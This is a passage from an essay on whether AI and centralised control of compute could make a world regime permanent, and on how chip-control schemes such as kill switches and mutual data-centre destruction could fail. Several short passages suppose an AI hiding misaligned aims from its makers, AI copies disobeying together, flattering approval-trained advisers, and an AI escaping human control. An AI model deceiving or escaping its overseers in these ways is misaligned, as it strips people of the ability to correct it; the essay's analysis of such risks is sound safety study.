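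Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the breakdowns of dictatorships led to a new autocracy. Unbroken periods of dictatorship therefore last longer than single regimes, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on how researchers define democracy. These longer periods also matter for existential risk, because a series of tyrants overthrowing one another could waste humanity's future as thoroughly as one party that ruled for ever, although each change of ruler would also be a chance for something better.

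All these regimes governed single countries with foreign neighbours and relied on human officials and soldiers. Most were authoritarian rather than totalitarian. The data can therefore provide a baseline, but we can't infer from them how long a world government with an AI workforce would last.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending every year, its chance of surviving for *T* years is:

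P(survival) = (1 − *h*)^*T*

The table applies the formula to several values of *h*. The 4.8% in the second row is the yearly chance that would produce the median of 14 years.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half of regimes have fallen after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | About 1 in a million | Practically zero |
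| 4.8% (typical autocracy) | 14 years | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | About 1,000 years | 93% | 50% |

A regime as durable as a monarchy would have to cut its yearly risk of ending by a factor of about 30 to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a typical autocracy would have to cut its risk by a factor of about 70. But 1,000 years is short compared with the time humanity might have left. A regime would need a yearly risk below one in a million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

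Removing one cause of collapse makes little difference to how long a regime lasts. As an invented example, suppose a regime's 2% yearly risk of collapse consists of 0.5 percentage points for the death of the leader, 0.6 for splits in the ruling group, 0.3 for revolt, 0.3 for defeat by a foreign power and 0.3 for officials losing faith in the system. If perfect surveillance made revolt impossible, the risk would fall to 1.7%, and half of such regimes would still collapse within about 40 years. A regime that removed every cause except loss of faith would have only a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To make a regime permanent, rulers would have to suppress nearly every cause at once, and every later generation of rulers would have to keep doing so.

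The formula can also make permanence look too unlikely, because nobody knows what *h* would be in a world unlike the present one. Suppose there is a 95% chance that no world regime could ever get its yearly risk of collapse below 2%, and a 5% chance that AI could reduce it to 0.01%. The chance that such a regime would last 1,000 years is then about 4.5%, almost all of it from the second possibility. The estimate therefore depends less on how long past autocracies lasted than on whether a new technology could make a regime much more durable.

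### Caplan's "Totalitarian Threat"

Caplan thinks succession was the main weakness of past totalitarian regimes. He thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse under Mikhail Gorbachev if the leadership had considered only hard-liners for his job. Future technology might help rulers choose such successors more reliably. Caplan mentions brain scans that expose secret sceptics, genetic engineering for obedience and drugs that make people docile. Medicine that kept the leader alive indefinitely would postpone succession.

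Caplan does not expect better surveillance to make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it had little need for more surveillance. The danger to the regime came from party members who hid their doubts until they reached the top, and surveillance would do little to find them. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2008. An official who drafts documents and thinks through problems with an AI assistant may reveal doubts that he would never mention to a colleague. A government that could read the traffic of data centres might identify a future Gorbachev decades before he became dangerous, though a careful sceptic would learn to hide his doubts from the assistant too.

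The existence of free countries also puts a totalitarian government in a difficult position. If it allows contact with them, its officials find out how badly their country is doing. If it cuts itself off, it stops learning from others and may fall so far behind that foreign powers can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have neither problem, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan points out that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

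A world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable as one under a single totalitarian government, because officials in each state would see the same misery everywhere. This matters for any plan to put the world's advanced chips under the joint control of Washington and Beijing. The two governments can check each other for hidden chips whatever their politics, but the comparison with freer societies that Caplan relies on disappears if both become totalitarian.

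Caplan put the chance at 5% that "a world totalitarian government" would arise within the next thousand years and then survive for at least a thousand more. He also estimated how certain developments would change the figure:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they wish | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
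| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These are guesses, as Caplan says, and he shows no calculation behind them. They imply that he put the chance of a single world state at no more than about one in five, since he gave a 25% risk under such a state and only 5% in total. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

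The number of countries changes Caplan's estimate 250-fold, far more than genetic screening does. By this reasoning, a chip register in each of 190 independent countries adds little to the danger, but an international agency that can force every country to obey may add a great deal. Caplan suggests that a global environmental body powerful enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because nearly everything in an economy affects the environment. A body that controlled compute could gain similar power in an economy that depended on AI.

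Caplan's greatest fear is that exaggerated warnings of disaster will lead people to accept a world government. But he concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. His argument can therefore show that control of AI is a mistake only if the danger from uncontrolled AI is small. In a 2008 blog post he said he thought it was, and named nuclear war as the only threat in the book that gave him pause.

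### "AGI and Lock-in"

Caplan's remedies for the succession problem all try to make people more obedient or longer-lived. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered a more radical remedy in *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 paper that Forethought now publishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. With AGI, they argue, an institution could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible, and the values could be good or bad. The argument goes roughly as follows:

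1. *Recording the values.* Later generations reinterpret constitutions and scriptures, because a text cannot answer questions its writers never considered. An AI system that held the founders' values could answer new questions as they would have done. So could a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a founder's brain.
2. *Preserving them.* Computers can copy software exactly, keep the copies in different places and compare them regularly to repair any errors.
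3. *Carrying them out.* AI systems do the work of officials, soldiers and police. Operators can start each one from the same stored original, so that it does not slowly change with experience, and have other systems check its decisions.
4. *Removing outside threats.* If the institution has most of the world's economic and military power, no rival can overthrow it.

Error correction is the best understood step. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong at the next check, and that the errors are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two copies fail:

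P(wrong result) = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001%. A few dozen copies would protect the data against almost any accident, but not against someone with the authority to change them all on purpose. Most regimes have changed their values through deliberate decisions by people with such authority.

*What is lock-in* quotes Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if a single AGI-based decision-maker stands at the top of the world order and its values do not change over time. By this definition, a dictator who merely owns many chips has not locked in his values, because he may change his mind and will eventually die.

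### Which conditions depend on control of compute

Recording and preserving values requires advanced AI and some secure computers, but not control over other people's computers. The table compares what a regime would need in order to remove each of the usual causes of collapse.

| Cause of collapse | What would remove it | Advanced AI | Control of other people's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | AI systems that keep the leader's aims | Needed, unless medicine can keep him alive | Not needed |
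| Splits in the ruling group | AI officials and soldiers that do not take sides | Needed | Helpful, because rebels inside the regime could not run their own AI |
| Revolt | Surveillance and force | Helpful | Helpful |
| Officials' loss of faith | Fewer human officials, and no free country for comparison | Needed to replace the officials | Helpful in keeping other countries weak |
| Defeat by a foreign power | Dominance over every other state | Probably needed | Needed worldwide, unless the regime can disarm its rivals in some other way |

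Control of other people's compute weakens opponents in three ways, which differ in how much hardware a government would have to control.

Most directly, control of computing denies a regime's opponents AI of their own. A regime whose AI systems could plan police operations, break into computers and run factories would have an enormous advantage over opponents who had to do everything themselves. But confiscating the world's chips once would not be enough. If the regime had 99% of all compute and doubled it every two years, while its opponents doubled their 1% every year, the opponents would catch up in about 13 years. To stay ahead for ever, the regime would also have to control chip factories and any new technology that could replace them.

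Controlling frontier chips does much less to stop private communication, because people can still encrypt messages on ordinary phones. But if opponents rely on large AI models to translate documents, examine evidence or organise supporters, a regime that watches the data centres can see what they are doing even when they encrypt their messages to one another.

The third effect is economic. Caplan notes that totalitarian governments took control of the economy partly to make citizens depend on the state for a living. In the Soviet Union this required an enormous bureaucracy. If AI did most of the work in an economy, an office that allocated compute could ruin a firm, a church or a region by cutting its share. Workers would also lose the leverage they get from striking, since the machines could carry on without them.

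Rulers might then have less reason to look after their people. 80,000 Hours points out that governments currently benefit from a healthy and contented population, because such people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. A government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would lose much of that incentive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that states, markets and cultures serve human interests largely because they need human participation, and that they could drift away from those interests without any coup once AI took over the work. Several oil-rich monarchies already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' labour, and they have been very durable. However, the monarchies of Jordan and Morocco have also lasted, with little oil.

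### Necessary, sufficient or only helpful?

Control of compute is not sufficient for lock-in. A government that controlled every advanced chip but still relied on human soldiers and officials would face most of the usual threats to its survival. The leader would die, ministers would plot and successors would want to govern differently. In the made-up example above, a regime that removed only the risks of revolt and foreign defeat would still have a 1.4% chance of falling each year, so half of such regimes would fall within about 50 years.

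A world regime could arise without centralised control built for safety. A company or a country could gain such a lead in AI that it dominated everybody else before any government had set up a register of chips. But to remain dominant, the regime would have to stop others from building powerful AI, which would be hard without controlling their access to chips or destroying their factories. Some control over other people's compute is therefore close to necessary for making a world regime permanent, even if it had nothing to do with how the regime arose.

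Control of chips would be most dangerous if it existed when AI systems first became able to replace soldiers and officials, since whoever held the control could then use both together. Nobody knows when that will be. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance of all human occupations being automated only by 2116. A temporary system of control might still be in place in 2047, but it could easily have ended by 2116.

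Proposals for control therefore also differ in how much they contribute to lock-in. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would halt the development of more advanced AI. If governments obeyed it themselves, no ruler would get the loyal AI workforce needed for the kind of lock-in that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. The danger would then come mainly from a government that secretly exempted its own projects or took over the system on the day the halt ended. Under Plan A, AI would reach the level of the most gifted humans by the mid-2030s, while both governments could still stop everyone's chips, so preventing lock-in would depend much more on the plan's protections against abuse.

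### Could a regime really hold on?

The most obvious obstacle to a permanent regime is conflict within the ruling group. AI soldiers could make it impossible for an officer to stage a coup, but the people who shared control of those soldiers could still quarrel over who should give the orders. If one of them won, the regime would depend on his life and his opinions. To remove that dependence, he would have to give the AI systems aims that nobody, including him, could change. Few rulers would want to lose the power to correct their mistakes, but if he kept that power, his successors would have it too, as would anyone who could deceive or threaten him.

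Defenders of the lock-in argument can reply that only one ruler has to make that choice. If each new ruler had a 5% chance of making it, then after 14 rulers it would be more likely than not that at least one had. Lock-in could therefore be a serious danger even if the regime's first rulers do not want it, provided that the regime lasts long enough for a later ruler to want it and that the technology works.

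Fear also makes the information that rulers receive less reliable. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan says such blunders happen partly because reporting bad news in a totalitarian state comes close to disloyalty. AI advisers have no families to protect, so they might be more honest. But developers train AI systems partly on people's approval, which already leads some systems to flatter their users. A ruler who punished unwelcome reports could train his AI advisers to leave them out. Mistakes would probably matter less to a regime with no rivals to exploit them, but they could still be fatal if, for example, the regime misjudged a pandemic. Caplan adds that totalitarian governments are good at achieving aims they take seriously, as Stalin did when he built nuclear weapons very quickly.

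New technology could also break the regime's hold on computing. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a monopoly based on a few factories may not last a century. A world regime could respond by banning the research. National governments can't do this for long because their rivals overtake them, but a regime without rivals would lose only the benefits of the research. However, it would have to catch every dangerous discovery for as long as it ruled, because missing one could end its rule. If a discovery slipped through and brought down the regime once every 500 years on average, its yearly risk of falling in this way would be 0.2% and its chance of lasting 1,000 years about 14%.

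The loyalty of the AI systems is a harder problem for the lock-in argument, because three of its four steps assume it. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably pursue chosen aims. Copying makes this more dangerous for a ruler, because human soldiers usually refuse orders one at a time, while a million copies of the same AI system share any hidden flaw and might all disobey on the same day. Error correction would preserve the flaw along with everything else. Using several different systems to check one another would reduce this risk but make a split possible again. Disloyal AI is an objection to permanent human tyranny but not to lock-in as such, because if the systems turned against the ruler, values that nobody had chosen could become permanent, and humanity might be no better off.

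The objection with the most historical support is that rival states persist. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that no totalitarian state has come close to the world dominance that stability would require. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours, which also accepts that a small group that seized one government, however powerful, would still be far from making all the important decisions. Bostrom once suggested to Caplan that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan answered that modern communications would prevent the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough.

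The debate in 2025 and 2026 is largely about how long a lead in AI would have to last before it became permanent. 80,000 Hours thinks that once AI can do AI research, the leading project might improve so quickly that competitors only a few months behind could never catch up. But it also gives reasons this might not happen. The acceleration might end early, letting others close the gap. Developers might get more of their progress from the computing used to run models than from expensive training, which would allow more companies to compete. Commercial competition could also keep making better AI available to everyone.

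Even a large lead in AI would not automatically give one government power over the others. A country with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible retaliation against a much stronger attacker, so a would-be world regime would have to disable those weapons or persuade their owners to give them up. Control of AI chips might offer a slower route to such power. If nearly every country depended on foreign-made chips that one government could stop, that government could weaken their economies and armies without invading. A country that kept its own chip factories, or older machines good enough to run its essential services, would be much harder to coerce.

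## How a central control system could itself fail catastrophically

Tyrants would have to succeed at many difficult things to make their rule permanent. A system for controlling the world's AI chips could also cause a disaster under officials who only wanted to keep people safe, if somebody stole the controls or the operators made a mistake.

### Losing control of the off switch

A stolen key or a faulty update would threaten humanity only if it stopped a large share of the world's advanced chips and the owners failed to restart them. Services that people need to survive would also have to depend on those chips and have no backup.

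An attacker might not even need to steal a key. In most designs a chip stops when its licence runs out, so it would be enough to block the servers that renew licences. If each chip renews only on the day its licence expires, and those days fall evenly over time, the damage follows a simple rule:

share of chips stopped = length of the outage ÷ length of a licence

A three-day outage would stop 10% of the chips if licences lasted 30 days, and all of them if licences lasted three days or less. Long licences give engineers time to make repairs, but they also let rule-breakers carry on for weeks. An authority could combine long licences with an emergency command that stops chips at once, but attackers would then try to steal that command.

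Which systems would stop depends on which chips contain the lock. A lock on AI chips in data centres would stop chatbots, coding assistants and some scientific computing. Most bank payments and hospital records run on ordinary processors, which would keep working unless somebody cut off the whole building. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, gives a more alarming list of systems that rely on the company's chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. But many of these machines contain their own chips, so they would stop only if the lock extended far beyond data centres.

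In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but nearly all the computers were working again within two weeks. A similar failure would be much more serious in an economy run by AI. In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37 (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo). Few people might then know how to run farms or power stations without AI. Even so, the outage would have to last for months in nearly every country to threaten humanity's survival, and engineers would be trying to end it throughout.

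Without an off switch, governments would have only cruder ways to stop a dangerous AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a study of their options by the research organisation RAND (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*). Governments could explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroyed computers and power grids below, or try to destroy the internet. Clark notes that such measures would cause huge collateral damage and might not work. Stopping selected chips would do far less harm, if the authority could reach the chips the AI was running on.

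### Nvidia's dispute with China

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator met Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor.

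Nvidia denied the accusation. In a public statement on 5 August, Reber also rejected proposals in the United States to require such controls. He called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

Reber's argument about a single point of failure applies even to a switch that the owner knows about and has agreed to. But he exaggerates when he cites the Clipper chip as proof that official access lets attackers in, because the flaw that Matt Blaze found let users escape surveillance and did not help outsiders eavesdrop. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers. Ansari's survey found that remote disablement still needed research, which makes a finished switch in the H20 less likely but can't rule out a secret one.

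Suspicion of off switches is a problem for an international agreement. China objected to the mere possibility that the United States held one, and under Plan A it would be asked to accept a real one in return for a switch over American chips.

### Mutual destruction of compute

Plan A calls its arrangement between the US and China "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and would need messages from the US. If either government caught the other breaking the deal, it could withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

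Kokotajlo wants new data centres to be easy to destroy because the deal would otherwise make a later race more dangerous. From about 2030 governments would hold back AI software while the amount of compute kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, about five times faster. The increases multiply:

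- By 2033, compute has grown by 10^2, so the explosion is 5^2 = 25 times faster.
- By 2040, compute has grown by 10^4, so the explosion is 5^4 = 625 times faster.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that extra compute cannot shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait however many chips they own. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the explosion's speed than to a forecast.

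Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects the victim to fire back. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone because the US would destroy China's in return. Plan A needs something different: a government that catches its rival cheating has to destroy the rival's data centres and accept the loss of its own. A rational government would do so only if:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe > harm from losing its data centres

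Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because whoever cheated could otherwise rebuild quickly, and this would wipe out most of the physical economy. It would also weaken China relative to the US. Plan A forecasts that the US will have 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20%, but only reserves in storage would survive the destruction, and the US would have 80% of those and China 8%. The benefit of the destruction would depend on what each country's leaders believed about AI, and a new president might not believe it was dangerous.

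Kokotajlo points to a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that makes the threat more credible. Nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, but he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. A government that agreed with him would have a strong reason to stop its own project as well as its rival's.

Nuclear forces are much harder to destroy than data centres. A country can still fire missiles from submarines after a surprise attack, so an enemy gains little by striking first. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres would invite seizure, sabotage or pre-emptive attack, and that a government might act hastily during a false alarm because it feared losing them.

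A critic of Plan A on LessWrong pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project was out of control. The critic also thought that a government whose economy relied less on AI than its rival's might start the destruction on purpose, expecting to gain an advantage.

Earlier in the exchange, one of the plan's authors had argued more generally that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban on a training method. Kokotajlo also expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to stay in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War. These arrangements would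 help governments interpret ambiguous evidence if they had months, but they might have only days.

In September 1983, a Soviet missile-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Forethought suggests that governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detected a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat of bombing more believable, but no person would check for a false alarm before an attack.

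A breakdown of the agreement could lead to catastrophe in two ways. If governments carried out the threat, they might lose the machines that fed their people, and they might end up in a nuclear war. If they did not, an intelligence explosion could happen faster than it would have without the agreement. Friedman reports that Plan A itself gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted only about two years.

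Forethought tentatively prefers to freeze the growth of hardware and let software improve slowly. Anyone who cheated would then have less compute to exploit. Governments could also easily allow more chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. However, with less compute, developers would have to rely more on systems whose reasoning people cannot read.

### Strikes on countries that refuse

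The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers would put growing pressure on any country that refused to join, up to disrupting a dangerous project by unspecified means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was more explicit in *Time* in March 2023. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war, because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone.

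Such a strike would end in existential catastrophe only if the target country retaliated, the fighting became nuclear, and the survivors were unable to rebuild. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would leave nuclear powers vulnerable to one another. If he is right, bombing a nuclear power's data centres would remain extremely dangerous. A rival would also have less reason to do it, because falling behind in AI would not leave it defenceless.

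States might attack one another's AI projects even without central control. Policymakers have discussed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage or bomb any project that comes close. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the idea unrealistic and argues that the AI race already gives governments more reason to strike first at a competitor's infrastructure. An agreement with inspections could calm the fears behind such strikes, but it could also lead members to attack a project they would otherwise have tolerated, if they felt the agreement obliged them to stop it.

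A slowdown might also extend a dangerous period. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks the main danger comes from the long wait before AGI, when states can easily misjudge their rivals' progress, and argues that faster development could make relations more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rapid development makes developers cut corners and could lead to accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Kreps's argument is strongest against a slowdown without inspections, since good inspections would reduce the uncertainty that worries her.

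### Mistakes that no rival can correct

A government that controlled compute could end up with the only project able to build advanced AI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that an American president might use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce chips to a government project. This could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere without nationalising any company, although experts dispute whether it would work. She takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

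An error becomes catastrophic if the project's leaders approve a dangerous system, the staff who see the danger fail to stop them, and nobody outside has the knowledge or computing power to contain the result. Hastings-Woodhouse concentrates on the staff, proposing a formal channel in which researchers' objections must receive a decision, and a board with the legal power to refuse new training runs. She also wants urgent warnings to reach the leaders quickly, and cites an American intelligence system set up in 1959 that, in its first year, cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Leaders can still ignore a fast warning, so the board's power to overrule them matters more.

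Whether one project is more dangerous than several depends on whether the others could contain one project's mistake. Suppose each project independently has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. With five projects, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and the chance that all five do is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. If a single mistake lets an AI escape human control for good, five projects are about four times as dangerous as one. But if any project that avoids the mistake can contain the damage, one project is 10,000 times as dangerous as five. Real projects copy one another's methods and make similar mistakes, so the advantage of having several would be much smaller.

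Kokotajlo argues that rivals might not correct every error, because a capable AI system might realise that its aims differ from its makers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Five companies could then all have the same problem without noticing. Séb Krier, by contrast, thinks that societies should mostly keep relying on trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as biological weapons. Trial and error works if the first failures are small and visible, so the disagreement is largely about whether early AI failures will be like that.

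Secrecy makes a central system's errors more likely to last. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which raises the risk of catastrophic accidents if they lead in AI. A secret project in a democracy could develop the same habits. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson leaned against having a single Western AGI project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

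Plan A is less exposed to this kind of failure than a single project. Each country would regulate its own companies, which would choose their own alignment methods, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. But American and Chinese regulators would coordinate those bans, so a method that both governments wrongly considered safe could spread to every company at once.

### Lost defences and slower growth

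Regulators can also go wrong by forbidding something people need. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that central control is particularly bad at finding new things. Planners can improve a known process, but breakthroughs come from many people trying different ideas, most of which fail. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, yet its centrally run electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley.

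Frey sees a milder version of the same weakness in Japan and Western Europe. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. Japan then lost ground when the important discoveries shifted to software. State planning in France and state-owned companies in Italy helped those countries catch up after the war but were poorly suited to the computer age. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new companies.

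These cases support Frey's general point, though the countries also differed in other ways, and none of them had a system of chip control. Part of his argument about AI was out of date when he made it. He noted that large language models scored only about 5% on a reasoning test called ARC despite having grown enormously. But in December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had announced that OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the test's first version when given a very large amount of computing. Frey also warns about private concentration, since Nvidia supplies about 92% of the specialised chips for training AI. An absence of government control would therefore not guarantee the competition he wants.

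Slower growth is harmful, but it is not an existential risk on its own. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century, while one that grows by 1% is less than three times as large. Many people would live poorer and shorter lives. But if humanity could survive for a million years, a century's delay would take only 0.01% of that time. Stagnation would have to be permanent and worldwide to destroy most of humanity's potential, and a regime that enforced it would face all the difficulties of lasting for ever.

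Delaying AI could do existential harm sooner if it left people without a defence they needed. Scott Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (artificial organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise) among the dangers AI might help prevent. To take invented numbers, if such dangers carried a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe every year and advanced AI would halve it, a ten-year delay would add about 0.5 percentage points of risk and a century's delay nearly five. But AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely, in which case delay would reduce the risk. Alexander concludes that a delay of decades would be acceptable but one of centuries would not.

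The argument applies more to MIRI's proposed halt than to Plan A, which predicts that the economy will grow by about 85% a year in 2032–33 even with the slowdown. That forecast is extraordinary, and if it is wrong, the slowdown could reduce growth far more than Plan A predicts.

### Which failures could become existential?

The table ranks the five failures by how plausibly each could reach existential scale, starting with the most plausible.

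| Failure | How it could become existential | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a single AI project | An AI system escapes human control for good | That AI will become capable enough, and that nobody could contain it |
| Breakdown of mutual compute destruction | A very fast intelligence explosion, or nuclear war | How much extra compute would speed up AI research, and how governments would react |
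| Conflict over enforcement | A nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers | That a strike would escalate so far, and that survivors could not rebuild |
| Lost defences and stagnation | A disaster that AI would have prevented, or a permanent halt to progress | That AI would prevent more dangers than it created |
| Loss of control over remote disablement | A worldwide collapse without recovery | That societies would depend on the chips completely and could not restart them |

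This ranking of failures depends on how much more has to go wrong after the initial failure. An AI that permanently escaped human control could be an existential catastrophe in itself, whereas a shutdown of chips would first have to cause a famine or a war. For readers who doubt that AI could escape human control, conflict over enforcement would rank first, because nuclear weapons already exist and governments have bombed other countries' reactors.

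Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. That figure doesn't separate catastrophes caused by the control system from those it failed to prevent, so it can't be used to estimate how much risk the system adds.

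## Weighing the risk of control against the risk of no control

Control could fail or fall into the wrong hands, but leaving AI uncontrolled is also dangerous, so the risks of control alone don't settle whether governments should build it. Nick Bostrom, the main target of Thierer's criticism in 2023, makes the best-known general argument for accepting more control.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

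Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough, people would have destroyed many cities. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a population of eight billion, would do such a thing whatever the penalty.

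Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no world authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

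He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza together. Humanity could recover from such devastation, so it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

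| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain by each doing slight damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
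| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone able to use the technology |

A nuclear test in 1954 showed how experts can miss a danger. American scientists expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Nine years earlier, their colleagues had correctly calculated that the first nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

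Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as an example of type 2a. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. As long as only a few companies and states can build such systems, preventing this requires agreements and inspections that bind those developers. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would contribute little, and Bostrom warns that stronger domestic policing could worsen conflict between states. But if people could build or run a dangerous AI on a few chips, the vulnerability would become type 1, and governments would have to watch nearly everyone. The hypothesis can therefore support control of data centres without supporting mass surveillance only while dangerous AI remains hard to build.

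### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Bostrom considers gentler responses and finds them insufficient. Ending all technological progress would be an existential catastrophe in its own right. Making people less violent would help surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Halving the number prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. Suppose the number required could lie anywhere in a range of four powers of ten, with each power equally likely. The share of cases in which halving helps is then:

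log₁₀(2) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.30 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.5%

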